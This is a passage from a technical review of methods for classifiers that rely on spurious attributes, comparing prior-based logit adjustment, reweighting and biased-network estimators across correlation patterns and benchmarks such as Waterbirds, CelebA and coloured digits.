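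The margin is also zero between two digits that are both rare in a colour, such as red 2s and red 3s. But if red 0s outnumbered red 1s by ten to one, the margin between them would be ln 10, or 2.30, even though both cells might still be ties. The adjustment uses the counts directly, without requiring anyone to decide which cells are ties, so the same formula applies to all four patterns when attributes are recorded.

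The training counts of the benchmarks give these margins:

| Dataset | Attribute value | Rarer label against the most common one | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land | Waterbird against landbird | 4.13 |
| | Water | Landbird against waterbird | about 1.75 |
| CelebA | Male | Blond against dark hair | 3.88 |
| | Female | Blond against dark hair | 1.14 |
| MultiNLI | Negation | Entailment against contradiction | 1.99 |
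| | Negation | Neutral against contradiction | 1.72 |
| | No negation | Contradiction against entailment | 0.16 |

In CelebA, the adjustment gives blond women an extra margin even though blond hair is correlated with being female, because dark-haired women outnumber blond women three to one. The adjustment therefore corrects for class imbalance as well as for the spurious attribute.

### Reweighting against adjustment

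In theory, neither method has an advantage. Menon and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a family of losses leads to the best balanced accuracy. For any positive numbers *δ<sub>y</sub>*, the loss weights class *y* by *δ<sub>y</sub>*/P(*y*) and adds the margin ln(*δ<sub>y′</sub>*/*δ<sub>y</sub>*). Setting *δ<sub>y</sub>* to P(*y*) gives adjustment with equal weights, and setting it to 1 gives inverse-size weighting with no margin. The same reasoning applies within an attribute column, so any gap between the methods on group-balanced accuracy must come from limited data or from the way networks train.

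Liu and colleagues ran two comparisons, both apparently on Corrupted CIFAR-10. In this dataset, each of ten classes of photographs goes with one kind of image corruption, such as a particular noise texture. This one-to-one pattern has 100 groups.

| Part of the network trained | Plain training | Reweighting | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 20.77% | 23.75% | 30.20% |
| Whole network, true group labels | 39.51% | 42.13% | 54.31% |

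For the first row, they give the dataset, its minority ratio (5%) and the measure (group-balanced accuracy). For the second, they give only "test accuracy", without a dataset. The second row very probably uses the same data and measure, because their main results for Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 5% include 39.42% for plain training and 54.55% for their full method, both on a group-balanced test set. Neither row gives worst-group accuracy or the variation between runs.

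A gap of 12 points is still large. It may partly reflect how the reweighting was tuned, since Idrissi and colleagues found that training settings can matter more than the choice of method. Group DRO, which also uses the true groups, reached 57.32% on that dataset in the main results, three points above the adjustment.

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) measured worst-group accuracy in *Beyond Invariance*. They trained networks to predict the label and the attribute together, with the log prior of each group in the loss, and compared this with methods from Idrissi's study. The table gives worst-group accuracies averaged over four runs, and the mean in the last column is calculated from them.

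| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.8% | 80.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 75.8% |
| Group subsampling | 88.9% | 87.1% | 67.9% | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.0% | 87.4% | 76.8% | 79.7% | 82.9% |
| Adjustment | 88.4% | 84.7% | 76.3% | 79.3% | 82.2% |

The adjustment does about as well as Group DRO except on CelebA, and it doesn't have to track which group currently has the highest loss. Its advantage over subsampling comes from the two text datasets. One of them, MultiNLI, is the many-to-one dataset on which both forms of group balancing did badly in Idrissi's experiments. The adjustment probably does better there because it keeps all the examples and hardly changes the scores of sentences without negation, whereas subsampling discards more than 95% of MultiNLI's examples.

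Combining full inverse-size weights with the full adjustment corrects for the group priors twice, so the scores approach ln P(*y* | *x*) − 2 ln P(*y*, *a<sub>x</sub>*). Adding the priors in training and subtracting them afterwards has the same effect, and Menon and colleagues warn against doing so. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) shows the effect for classes in an experiment, again with CIFAR-100 and a hundredfold imbalance. All three versions also used the paper's own data augmentation.

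| Correction | All classes | Common classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 45.8% | 64.3% | 18.2% |
| Adjustment | 47.2% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Both | 45.0% | 48.7% | 31.4% |

Correcting twice lowered overall accuracy, as the theory predicts, but produced the best result for the rare classes. Someone who cares about the worst group might accept the lower overall accuracy.

### Does the adjustment cure geometric skew?

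Liu and colleagues argue that reweighting addresses only statistical skew, which they attribute to the slow convergence of gradient descent. They argue that the adjustment also reduces geometric skew, because it encourages larger margins for rare groups. In their networks for coloured digits and Waterbirds, the rare groups had larger training margins than the common ones.

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, give a reason to doubt that this lasts. With two labels, an offset *ι* changes the loss on an image with margin *m* to

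$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\iota - m}\right) \approx e^{\iota}\, e^{-m} \quad \text{for large } m$$

Once the margins are large, an offset of 4.57 has the same effect as a weight of 97, and it loses that effect in the same way. For linear classifiers on linearly separable data, Kini et al. prove that weights and additive offsets both stop mattering as the classifier's parameters grow in magnitude. The classifier converges to the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, which still has the geometric skew.

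To change that limit, one has to *multiply* the scores in the loss. If the loss uses only a quarter of the score of a rare image, the classifier needs a score four times as high to get the same loss. The earlier example with shape and colour shows what this can do. The least clear aligned image had *s* = 1, the least clear conflicting one had *s* = 5, and the score was *ws* + *ca*. If the conflicting image must have *δ* times the margin of the aligned one, the conditions become

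$$w + 2c = 1, \qquad 5w - 2c = \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{1+\delta}{6}, \quad c = \frac{5-\delta}{12}$$

With *δ* = 1, both weights are 1/3, as before. With *δ* = 5, the colour weight *c* is zero, which removes the skew. This correct value is the ratio between the clarity of the two images, which can't be calculated from group sizes. Kini and colleagues instead use a rule of thumb, the ratio of group sizes to the power 0.3. For 970 and 10 images, it gives a *δ* of 3.9, which is close to 5 only by luck. This would shrink the range of misclassified conflicting images from *s* < 2 to about *s* < 0.2.

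Multiplying also has drawbacks. At the start of training, when all scores are near zero, a small multiplier acts like a small weight and slows learning on the rare group. Kini's group add an offset to compensate. *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* (2024) raises a related objection. Examples from very rare classes often have negative margins, meaning that the classifier gets them wrong, and a small multiplier makes these errors look less serious.

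Kini and colleagues tested the methods on Waterbirds with 300 passes over the data, long enough for the limit to matter. Averaged over ten runs, worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with plain training, 70.1% with offsets, 75.4% with multipliers and 76.7% with both. The order fits the theorem, but it is weaker evidence about the adjustment by ln P(*y*, *a*), because the experiment used a different rule of thumb to set the offsets. As printed, the formula for these offsets gives the rare groups the smaller offset, which contradicts their own analysis, so there may be a misprint.

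Offsets did much better when they used the logarithms of the class priors and training ran for a more usual 200 passes. On CIFAR-10 with rare classes, balanced accuracy was 72.6% with weights, 80.8% with offsets and 79.6% with multipliers, although the offsets and multipliers were tuned on the same images used for the final scores.

The adjustment counters geometric skew while margins stay moderate, which can be the whole of an ordinary training run, but it loses that effect if training goes on long enough, so "cure" is too strong a word. Liu et al. attribute the poor result of reweighting in their last-layer test to its convergence to the maximum-margin classifier, but the adjustment converges to the same classifier. Since the two methods still differed by 6 points, either training must have stopped well short of that limit or a single linear layer could not separate the images.

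### Balanced accuracy is not the worst group

The derivation shows that the adjusted predictions maximise the mean of the group accuracies, but this doesn't guarantee that the lowest will be high. Suppose that 60% of the red 2s and 50% of the red 3s are smudged, that smudged 2s and 3s look the same, and that the classifier recognises all the clear ones. Because smudging is slightly more common among the 2s, the rule with the highest mean labels every smudged image 2, which misclassifies half of the red 3s.

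| Treatment of smudged images | Red 2s | Red 3s | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 in 45% of cases, at random | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Lowering mean accuracy by 2 points would raise worst-group accuracy by 23 points. The two groups can be the same size, in which case the adjustment between them is zero. The best offsets for the worst group depend on how hard each group is, which is learned from accuracy on validation images, not from group counts.

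The proof also assumes that a group's training images resemble its test images. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this assumption is hard to satisfy for rare classes, because a few examples do not cover the variety of the test images. Ten red 1s, for example, will not include every way of writing a 1. The formula treats the network's probabilities for red 1s as correct, but they may be the least reliable.

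### Project-Probe-Aggregate: adjusting scores for whole groups

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) applies the adjustment to CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions. The method keeps CLIP fixed and trains a single linear layer on its features, with one score per group instead of one per label. The loss adds *τ* ln P(*y*, *a*) to each score. After training, the method sums the weights of all groups with the same label, which gives an ordinary label classifier that does not need the attribute at test time.

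The full method estimates the groups without attribute labels, but the paper also includes a version that uses the true groups. These are worst-group accuracies with the smaller of the paper's two main CLIP models. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the spurious attribute.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training of the linear layer | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
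| Estimated groups, no adjustment | 54.4% | 29.4% | 86.2% |
| Estimated groups, adjustment | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| True groups, adjustment | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

Predicting groups instead of labels is not enough on its own, since the adjustment adds another 62 points on CelebA. The best values of *τ* for the worst group were 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, close to the theoretical value of 1. Average accuracy fell steadily as *τ* rose. All three datasets have two labels and two attribute values, so these results again cover only the one-to-one pattern.

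The proof that this classifier is optimal has a gap. The best rule adds up P(*y*, *a* | *x*)/P(*y*, *a*), which means adding the *exponentials* of the adjusted group scores. Zhu and colleagues treat the exponential of a score as proportional to the score and add the scores themselves. The two sums can disagree, as in this invented case of a red image:

| Label | Adjusted score, red | Adjusted score, green | Sum of scores | Sum of exponentials |
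|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −6 | −2 | **54.6** |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | **1** | 7.8 |

The image is clearly red, so the green scores should hardly count, but they determine the answer in the plain sum. The two rules agree if each adjusted score is a label part plus an attribute part, because the attribute part then adds the same amount to every label. Kirichenko and colleagues found that scores on Waterbirds roughly split this way, which may be why the plain sum works so well in practice. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by adding probabilities instead of scores.

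### When the mix of groups changes again

Group-balanced accuracy treats the test data as if all groups were equally common. If they have some other mix, the same reasoning gives the label with the highest average accuracy on it. One divides by the old prior and multiplies by the new one:

$$P_{\text{test}}(y,a \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{P_{\text{train}}(y,a \mid x)}{P_{\text{train}}(y,a)}\; P_{\text{test}}(y,a)$$

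Sun and colleagues estimate the new prior from unlabelled test images. Starting from the training prior, they compute the group probabilities of every test image, take the average as the new prior, and repeat until the prior stops changing. The method requires calibrated probabilities and the same distribution of images within each group as in training.

One experiment tested the adapted classifier on two-class coloured digits, with a strong correlation between colour and class in training and 21 test mixes that ranged from a perfect correlation to a perfectly reversed one. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the classifier gives a random image of one class a higher score than a random image of the other. Plain training got steadily worse as the test mix moved away from the training mix, while subsampling and the balanced adjustment stayed about level. The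 adapted classifier matched those two methods where colour carried no information and beat them towards both ends, because a classifier that has adapted to a reversed correlation can use it as well as the original one. Results were similar on chest X-rays, with sex as the attribute.

On the Waterbirds test set, where backgrounds are much more evenly balanced than in training, adaptation raised average accuracy from 93.2% with plain training to 95.2%. On CivilComments, average accuracy was 85.0% with adaptation and 88.0% with plain training.

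Raising average accuracy can lower accuracy on the rare groups. In the worked example, if 70% of the red test images are 0s and the other three digits share the rest equally, the adapted classifier still classifies the red 1 as a 1. At 80%, it again classifies it as a 0. Sun's group therefore left out the adaptation step for their worst-group results and kept the balanced adjustment.

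## Estimating the priors when the attribute is not recorded

The corrected loss requires the colour of every training image and the share of images in every group. When the colours are not recorded, Liu and colleagues estimate both with a second network, which they train alongside the classifier and bias towards relying on colour. This network predicts digits, so they have to convert its predictions into colours, and the conversion depends on the pattern of correlation.

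### A network trained to follow the colour

Nam and colleagues introduced the deliberately biased network in Learning from Failure (LfF). They found that plain training does not bias a network enough. With 99% of the coloured digits aligned, a plainly trained network still recognised 44.8% of the conflicting test images, whereas their biased network did little better than guess. They trained it with *generalised cross-entropy*:

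$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches 0, the formula becomes the ordinary loss, −ln *p*. For larger *q*, the formula multiplies each image's ordinary effect on the network by *p<sup>q</sup>*. With *q* at 0.7, an image whose label has a probability of 99% keeps 99% of its effect, and an image at 1% keeps only 4%. Aligned images soon reach high probabilities, so they dominate training, and the network learns little from the exceptions.

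The change of loss is essential to LfF. When Nam's group trained the biased network with the ordinary loss instead, the final classifier's balanced accuracy fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, about the same as with plain training.

Generalised cross-entropy also makes the outputs easier to translate. A colour-only network trained with the ordinary loss on the one-to-one toy table gives a red image a 97% probability of being a 0, because 97% of red images are 0s, even though the image is completely red. Under generalised cross-entropy, the best colour-only output is proportional to each digit's share of the colour raised to the power 1/(1 − *q*). With *q* at 0.7, a red image gets a probability of more than 99.999% of being a 0. The exact value of *q* matters little between 0.3 and 0.9, where Liu's group got between 88.6% and 90.7% on Waterbirds, but they got 84.2% at 0.1.

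Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification*, had already combined a biased network with a prior-adjusted loss. Their task was to detect pneumonia when 90% to 99% of the training images came from the hospital collection that matched the diagnosis. With two diagnoses and two sources, this correlation was one-to-one. They trained the biased network first, converted its outputs into a fixed guess at each image's source, and then trained the classifier. With 99% of training images aligned, the area under the ROC curve, averaged over aligned and conflicting images, was 52.0% with plain training, 70.9% with LfF and 75.0% with their method. Group DRO, which used the true sources, reached 79.7%.

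### One-to-one: reading the colour from the predicted digit

In a one-to-one pattern, each digit stands for one colour. If the biased network calls an image a 0, the method records it as red. The image's true label is known, so a 1 that the network calls a 0 goes into the cell for red 1s. To estimate the priors, every image adds its colour probabilities to the row of its own label:

$$\hat{P}(y,a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i:\; y_i = y} P(a \mid x_i)$$

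The classifier then trains with the corrected loss from the previous section, using the most probable colour of each image and these estimated priors. At test time, it no longer needs the biased network.

The biased network changes during training, so the estimate must be updated as well. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of updating it on digits with a minority ratio of 0.5%. Averaging over the whole training set once per pass gave clearly lower accuracy than averaging over each batch of 256 images or keeping a moving average of the batches. They suspect that the delay in the once-per-pass estimate harms early training. They chose the moving average, which gives half its weight to the newest batch.

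The size of the margins may also matter. At this ratio, a conflicting group has about three images among 55,000, so one appears in roughly one batch in 80. That batch alone raises the estimate for the group's cell to half of 1/256, or 0.2%, although the true prior is 0.005%. The margin against the aligned digit is then about 3.9 instead of the 7.6 that the true priors imply. The moving average thus makes the correction much milder than the theoretical one, which may make training easier.

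This calculation assumes that the method averages over whole batches, as the paper's text describes. The printed pseudocode instead updates only the cell that an image falls into, moving it towards the biased network's confidence in the colour. Each cell would be close to 1 after a few updates, and the correction would disappear, so the pseudocode is probably a loose summary.

Memorisation is a more serious danger. If the biased network memorises the label of a particular red 1, the method records the image as green and treats it as aligned. Luo and colleagues tried to counter this by training a new biased network on the previous one's predictions, which strengthens the bias.

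### Many-to-one: adding the outputs of labels that share a colour

In the many-to-one toy table, 0 and 1 are both mostly red, so the biased network can call a red image either a 0 or a 1. Liu's group adds the two probabilities to get the probability of red:

$$P(\text{red} \mid x) = p_0(x) + p_1(x)$$

If we wrongly assume a one-to-one pattern, we treat the two outputs as two different colours, "colour of 0" and "colour of 1". This does no harm as long as the biased network ignores shape, because it then splits its prediction for every red image evenly between the two outputs, and all the estimated priors for red 0s and 1s are equal. But such a split would misclassify half of the red images, so training strongly pushes the network to learn the difference between a 0 and a 1.

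Suppose it gives red 0s an average of 90% for 0 and 10% for 1, and the reverse for red 1s. Suppose also that it recognises blue and yellow perfectly and splits red 2s and 3s evenly between 0 and 1. The estimated priors under the one-to-one assumption are then as follows.

| Digit | "Colour of 0" | "Colour of 1" | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2205 | 0.0245 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.0245 | 0.2205 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
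| 2 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.245 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.0025 | 0.245 |

Suppose a red 0 is carelessly written. The biased network assigns it a probability of 70% for 0 and 30% for 1, while the evidence in the whole image supports 80% for 0 and 20% for 1. Before the correction, the log-odds of 0 against 1 are ln(80/20), or 1.39.

| | Correct map | One-to-one assumption |
|---|---|---|
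| Recorded colour | Red (70% + 30%) | "Colour of 0" (70%) |
| Prior of 0 in that colour | 0.245 | 0.2205 |
| Prior of 1 in that colour | 0.245 | 0.0245 |
| Margin between 0 and 1 | 0 | ln 9 = 2.20 |
| Corrected lead of 0 over 1 | 1.39 | −0.81 |
| Prediction | 0 | 1 |

The margin of 2.20 is unnecessary, because red favours neither digit. It penalises the classifier when its prediction from shape matches the biased network's, even though shape is what the classifier is supposed to learn. However, the wrong margin changes the answer only for doubtful images, where the odds in favour of the biased network's choice are below nine to one. Most handwritten 0s and 1s are much easier to tell apart than that. The harm might be greater if 4 and 9 shared a colour, because their shapes are more similar.

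The one-to-one assumption also distorts the margins of the rare groups. With the correct map, a red 2 needs a margin of 4.58 against both 0 and 1. If the method wrongly records red as the "colour of 0", the margin becomes 5.17 against 0 and 2.98 against 1. The error does not affect blue 0s.

### One-to-many: splitting one label's output

When digit 0 is sometimes red and sometimes green, the output for 0 has to be divided between the two colours. Liu's group uses a clustering method from *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* (Seo, Lee and Han, 2021).

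Seo and co-authors noticed that images with the same attribute value tend to lie close together in the features of a plainly trained network, even though the network never saw the attribute. They therefore group the images of each class into eight clusters and treat each cluster as a *pseudo-attribute*. They then train a new network in which every image in cluster *k* gets the weight

$$w_k = \frac{\text{average loss in cluster } k}{\text{number of images in cluster } k}$$

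so that small, difficult clusters count most. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 41.0% to 82.5%, compared with 87.9% for Group DRO with recorded sex. Using only the cluster sizes gave 76.6%, and using only the losses gave 57.4%. The number of clusters mattered little once there were at least four. On coloured digits with 95% of images aligned, balanced accuracy rose from 74.5% to 85.3%, about the same as with LfF (85.2%).

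Liu and colleagues use these weights to split the output for digit 0:

$$P(\text{red} \mid x) = \frac{w_1}{w_1 + w_2}\, p_0(x), \qquad P(\text{green} \mid x) = \frac{w_2}{w_1 + w_2}\, p_0(x)$$

Taken literally, this formula doesn't distinguish red images from green ones. The weights belong to whole clusters, so every image gets the same split, and the colour with the larger weight always gets the larger share. That colour would tend to be the rarer one, because larger clusters have smaller weights. The paper describes the clusters as pseudo-labels, so the experiments may have used each image's own cluster instead.

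A fixed split also leaves the margins unchanged. It multiplies the estimated priors of all digits in red by the same factor, and this factor cancels in the ratio of any two. It can change only the recorded colour of a doubtful image, since half of the probability for 0 may be less than the whole probability for another digit.

Separating red from green perfectly would make no difference in the one-to-many toy table. Treating them as one colour gives 970 zeros and 20 ones, a ratio of 48.5, and each colour alone gives 485 to 10, which is the same ratio. The split matters when the colours are unequal. With 800 red zeros and 170 green zeros, and still 10 of each colour for every other digit, the correct margins would be 4.38 for red and 2.83 for green, but merging the colours would give 3.88 for both.

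### Many-to-many: the attribute map

For a many-to-many pattern, Liu's group proposes combining the two procedures. Someone has to supply an *attribute map*, a list of which labels go with which attribute values. Writing this list takes far less work than recording the colour of each image. In the many-to-many toy table, we would use the map to add the outputs for 0 and 1 to get "red or green", and those for 2 and 3 to get "blue or yellow". This gives the right margin of ln 49, or 3.89, without any splitting.

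The combination works less well if the digits and colours don't fall into separate blocks. Suppose digit 0 is usually red or green, 1 is green or blue, and 2 is blue or red, with 1% of each digit in the remaining colour. A network that uses only colour gives a red image a 50% probability of being a 0 and 50% of being a 2. Splitting each digit's probability equally between its two usual colours gives an estimate of 50% red, 25% green and 25% blue for that image. Averaged over the training set, the estimated share of red is about 37.5% for the 0s and 25% for the 1s, while the true shares are 49.5% and 1%. The estimated margin between the two digits is therefore about 0.4 instead of 3.9, so the correction almost disappears.

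Counting each image only under its most probable colour would fix the problem in this example, but it departs from the averaging formula and works only while the biased network can't tell 0 from 2 by shape. Nobody appears to have tested the method on a many-to-many pattern.

### Two other uses of the biased network

Liu and colleagues compare their correction with LfF and with Lee and colleagues' disentangled feature augmentation (DFA). Neither LfF nor DFA estimates priors, so neither needs an attribute map.

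LfF trains both networks at the same time and weights each image in the classifier's loss by its *relative difficulty*:

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{loss of biased network}}{\text{loss of biased network} + \text{loss of classifier}}$$

If a red 1 has a loss of 4 under the biased network and 0.5 under the classifier, its weight is 0.89. A red 0 with losses of 0.05 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.09. In a many-to-one pattern, a red 1 that the biased network mistakes for a 0 also gets a high weight, which resembles the needless margin.

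DFA addresses a lack of variety among conflicting images, which reweighting can't fix. Lee et al. varied how many different conflicting images were available and how often training used them, and found that variety mattered more than frequency. Balanced accuracy was 67.2% when 1% of the images in the set were conflicting and training drew them half of the time. It was 78.0% with 5% conflicting images, even though training drew them only 1% of the time.

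Their method therefore creates new combinations of digit and colour. One part of the network learns features for the digit and another for the colour, and LfF's weights help keep them apart. After 10,000 training steps, the method starts swapping the colour features between images, which pairs, for example, the shape of a green 1 with the colour of a red 0. At a minority ratio of 1%, separating the features raised balanced accuracy from 52.1% to 74.0%, and swapping raised it to 81.7%. Swapping from the start gave only 72.3%, because the two kinds of features were not yet separate.

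Liu's full method includes Group MixUp, a simpler device for the same purpose. It blends an image that the biased network misclassifies with a correctly classified image of the same label, and blends their priors in the same proportion. In an experiment on photographs of faces, the label was age, the spurious attribute was sex, and 0.5% of the training images were conflicting. Accuracy on conflicting test images was 56.9% with plain training, 63.2% with blending alone, 66.5% with the correction alone and 69.7% with both. LfF reached 62.2%.

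Nam's group had concluded, by contrast, that weighting the loss generally works better than changing predictions or scores. When they used the biased network to mask the classifier's predictions instead of weighting the loss, balanced accuracy on the most strongly correlated digits was 36.4%, compared with 63.4% for LfF. This doesn't contradict Liu's result, because Nam's mask used the biased network's prediction for each image, whereas Liu's correction uses averages over groups.

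### Results on coloured digits

Liu and colleagues used the mild versions described earlier, in which the digits 0 and 1 share a colour (many-to-one) or 0 has two colours (one-to-many). The table shows group-balanced accuracy at four minority ratios. "Assumed one-to-one" means the method treated each digit as having its own colour, and "correct map" means it used the procedure for the actual pattern.

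| Pattern | Method | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Plain training | 35.19% | 52.09% | 65.86% | 82.17% |
| | LfF | 52.50% | 61.89% | 71.03% | 80.57% |
| | DFA | 65.22% | 81.73% | 84.79% | 89.66% |
| | Correction | 71.25% | 82.25% | 86.21% | 91.16% |
| Many-to-one | Plain training | 31.13% | 50.89% | 57.92% | 82.19% |
| | LfF | 46.22% | 69.32% | 73.33% | 82.57% |
| | DFA | 64.70% | 77.28% | 84.19% | 90.17% |
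| | Correction, assumed one-to-one | 65.32% | 78.05% | 84.24% | 90.30% |
| | Correction, correct map | 65.06% | 78.57% | 84.50% | 90.30% |
| One-to-many | Plain training | 38.47% | 48.41% | 67.41% | 80.61% |
| | LfF | 52.79% | 66.07% | 75.09% | 83.50% |
| | DFA | 70.11% | 78.75% | 83.06% | 90.41% |
| | Correction, assumed one-to-one | 72.02% | 79.50% | 83.24% | 90.83% |
| | Correction, correct map | 72.26% | 80.10% | 84.10% | 91.25% |

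The first three one-to-one rows come from Lee's paper. Liu's table lists 84.79% for LfF at a ratio of 5%, where Lee's has 80.57%. Liu's number is probably a copying error, because 84.79% is also Lee's result for DFA at 2%. The table above uses Lee's figure for LfF.

The correct map changes the results by less than one point in every case. For many-to-one, the differences are −0.26, +0.52, +0.26 and 0 points as the ratio rises. For one-to-many, they are +0.24, +0.60, +0.86 and +0.42. Liu's group does not report how much the results varied between runs for these two patterns. In the one-to-one experiment, the correction's standard deviation ranged from 1.0 to 3.2 points, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

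These results fit the calculations above. The needless margin affects only doubtful 0s and 1s, and splitting the output of digit 0 hardly changes the margins. Because so few digits are affected, the experiments don't rule out that the map matters where many labels share attribute values.

The correction's lead over DFA also shrinks outside the one-to-one pattern. With the correct map and a ratio of 0.5%, the lead is 6.0 points for one-to-one, 2.2 for one-to-many and 0.4 for many-to-one. Liu and colleagues write that their method consistently outperforms the baselines. This is true of the printed averages, but several of the gaps are well below one point.

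It is harder to say whether the pattern itself affects accuracy. With plain training, many-to-one has the lowest accuracy at ratios of 0.5% and 2%, and one-to-many at 1% and 5%. The number of tied cells explains little of this. If each of the other digits has its own colour, a colour-first classifier would score 10% in the one-to-one and one-to-many sets and 11% in the many-to-one set.

Differences between laboratories may be larger than differences between patterns. Nam's group reported 63.4%, 74.0%, 80.5% and 85.4% for LfF on one-to-one digits, 5 to 12 points higher than Lee's results for the same method. Plain training at the 0.5% ratio gave almost identical results in the two papers (35.3% and 35.2%), so the data can't explain the gap at that ratio. Lee's group used a learning rate ten times as high, which may be part of the reason. Comparing Lee's one-to-one results with Liu's runs on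 the other patterns is uncertain in the same way.

All these figures are balanced accuracies. The 65.06% obtained with the correct map in the many-to-one experiment would be possible even if 31 of the 90 groups had an accuracy of zero. Such low accuracy can occur in practice. LfF, for example, had a worst-group accuracy of 0.0% on the five-class digits.

Liu's group does report worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, which are both one-to-one:

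| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 62.9% | 46.9% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| DFA | 87.7% | 84.1% |
| Correction | 90.5% | 88.1% |
| Group DRO, recorded attributes | 91.4% | 88.9% |

The correction comes within a point of Group DRO on both datasets without attribute labels for the training images.

### Doing without the map

Many later methods assume a pattern without shared attribute values. *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) mentions that one class can have several predominant attribute values, or several classes can share one, but it defines its problem with equal numbers of classes and values. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) allows a class to have several majority values, but a majority value of one class can occur only in a minority of any other class. This permits one-to-many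 patterns but not many-to-one.

Mertia's group looks for pairs of images that have different labels but very similar features in a pretrained network. In the UrbanCars dataset, 94.8% of the selected pairs shared a background or a second object, compared with 18.1% of all pairs with different labels. The method assumes that every pair with a shared attribute contains one aligned image and one conflicting image. This would be wrong for a red 0 and a red 1 in the many-to-one table, because both are aligned.

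*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) offers a correction that can discover shared values from the data. It trains two networks on random halves of the training set and uses each to predict the other half, so that neither can rely on memorised images. It then tabulates how often each predicted label goes with each true label, and uses this table to convert a prediction into the correction:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \sum_{y'} P(\text{true label } y \mid \text{predicted } y')\; p(y' \mid x)$$

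The classifier trains with ln *p̄*(*y* | *x*) added to its scores instead of the log prior. If the first two networks use only colour in the many-to-one toy table, half of the images they classify as 0 are 1s. The table of predictions then gives 0 and 1 the same correction, so there is no needless margin. The needless margin returns if the networks also use shape to separate 0 from 1.

The paper reports that the method reached 74.6% worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, the many-to-one dataset among the usual benchmarks, compared with 67.9% for plain training, 70.2% for LfF and 73.4% for Group DRO with recorded attributes. Compared with Liu's correction, it was 2.4 points lower on Waterbirds and 2.4 points higher on CelebA. For all of these results, the researchers used group labels on the validation data to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Without any group labels, the method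 reached 73.0% on MultiNLI.

Delzer and Bender guessed the groups with SpRAy, which clusters maps of the pixels that a network relied on. For some datasets the guessed groups were too poor to use, and for the others, corrections based on them generally scored lower than corrections based on the true groups.

If some attribute labels exist for validation, they can be used for training as well as for choosing settings. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses them to train a network that predicts the attribute, then runs Group DRO with the predictions. To balance the groups, it adjusts how confident a prediction must be before it is used to train the attribute network. With 993 labelled images for CelebA and 4,123 labelled sentence pairs for MultiNLI, at most 1.5% of the data, it came close to the worst-group accuracy of full attribute labels. The network predicts "red"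 or "green" directly, so nobody has to translate digits into colours, and the same procedure applies to all four patterns.

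## When some label and attribute combinations never occur in training

Every correction described so far needs at least a few training images in each group. The one-to-one toy table has only 10 red 1s, but giving each a weight of 25 can increase their influence on training. If red 1s appear in the test data but not in the training data, they are a *missing combination*, and reweighting cannot help because there are no red 1s to weight. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) point out in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* that real images vary in so many attributes that no realistic dataset can cover every combination.

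### What an empty cell does to weights and priors

An empty group has no defined weight. Subsampling also fails, because cutting every group to the size of the smallest would leave no images. The usual fix is to exclude the empty groups from the calculation, which balances only the groups that exist.

Suppose we move all the images in each conflicting cell of the toy tables to the tied cells in the same row.

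| Emptied toy table | Images per filled cell | Group weight |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 1,000 | 1 |
| Many-to-one | 1,000 | 1 |
| One-to-many | 500 (digit 0), 1,000 (others) | 1.6 (digit 0), 0.8 (others) |
| Many-to-many | 500 | 1 |

In three of the four tables every weight is 1, so reweighting is the same as plain training. In the one-to-many table, reweighting if anything does harm, because it makes digit 0 count twice as much as any other digit and leaves the link between digit and colour as strong as before.

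When a label never occurs with a colour, its prior for that colour is zero and the log of that prior is minus infinity. Prior adjustment adds this to the label's score in the training loss, which fixes the label's probability at zero for that colour. Tsirigotis and colleagues describe the log prior as a soft mask over unlikely labels, and a prior of zero makes the mask hard. In the emptied many-to-many table, the loss on a red image then compares only 0 with 1. Plain training would lower the score for 2 on red images, since no red image is a 2. The mask removes that effect without replacing it, so the loss never compares 0 with 2 on any image. In the one-to-one table, each colour has only one digit left, which gets a probability of 1 whatever the scores are, so the loss is zero on every image and the network learns nothing.

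Adding a small invented count to every cell avoids the infinity, and the Bayesian estimate that Tsirigotis and colleagues mention amounts to doing this. But the margin then depends on the count chosen. In the emptied one-to-one table, adding one image per cell gives a margin of ln 1,001, or 6.9, and adding a tenth of an image gives 9.2. Whatever its size, a margin for red 1s affects training only if the training set contains red 1s.

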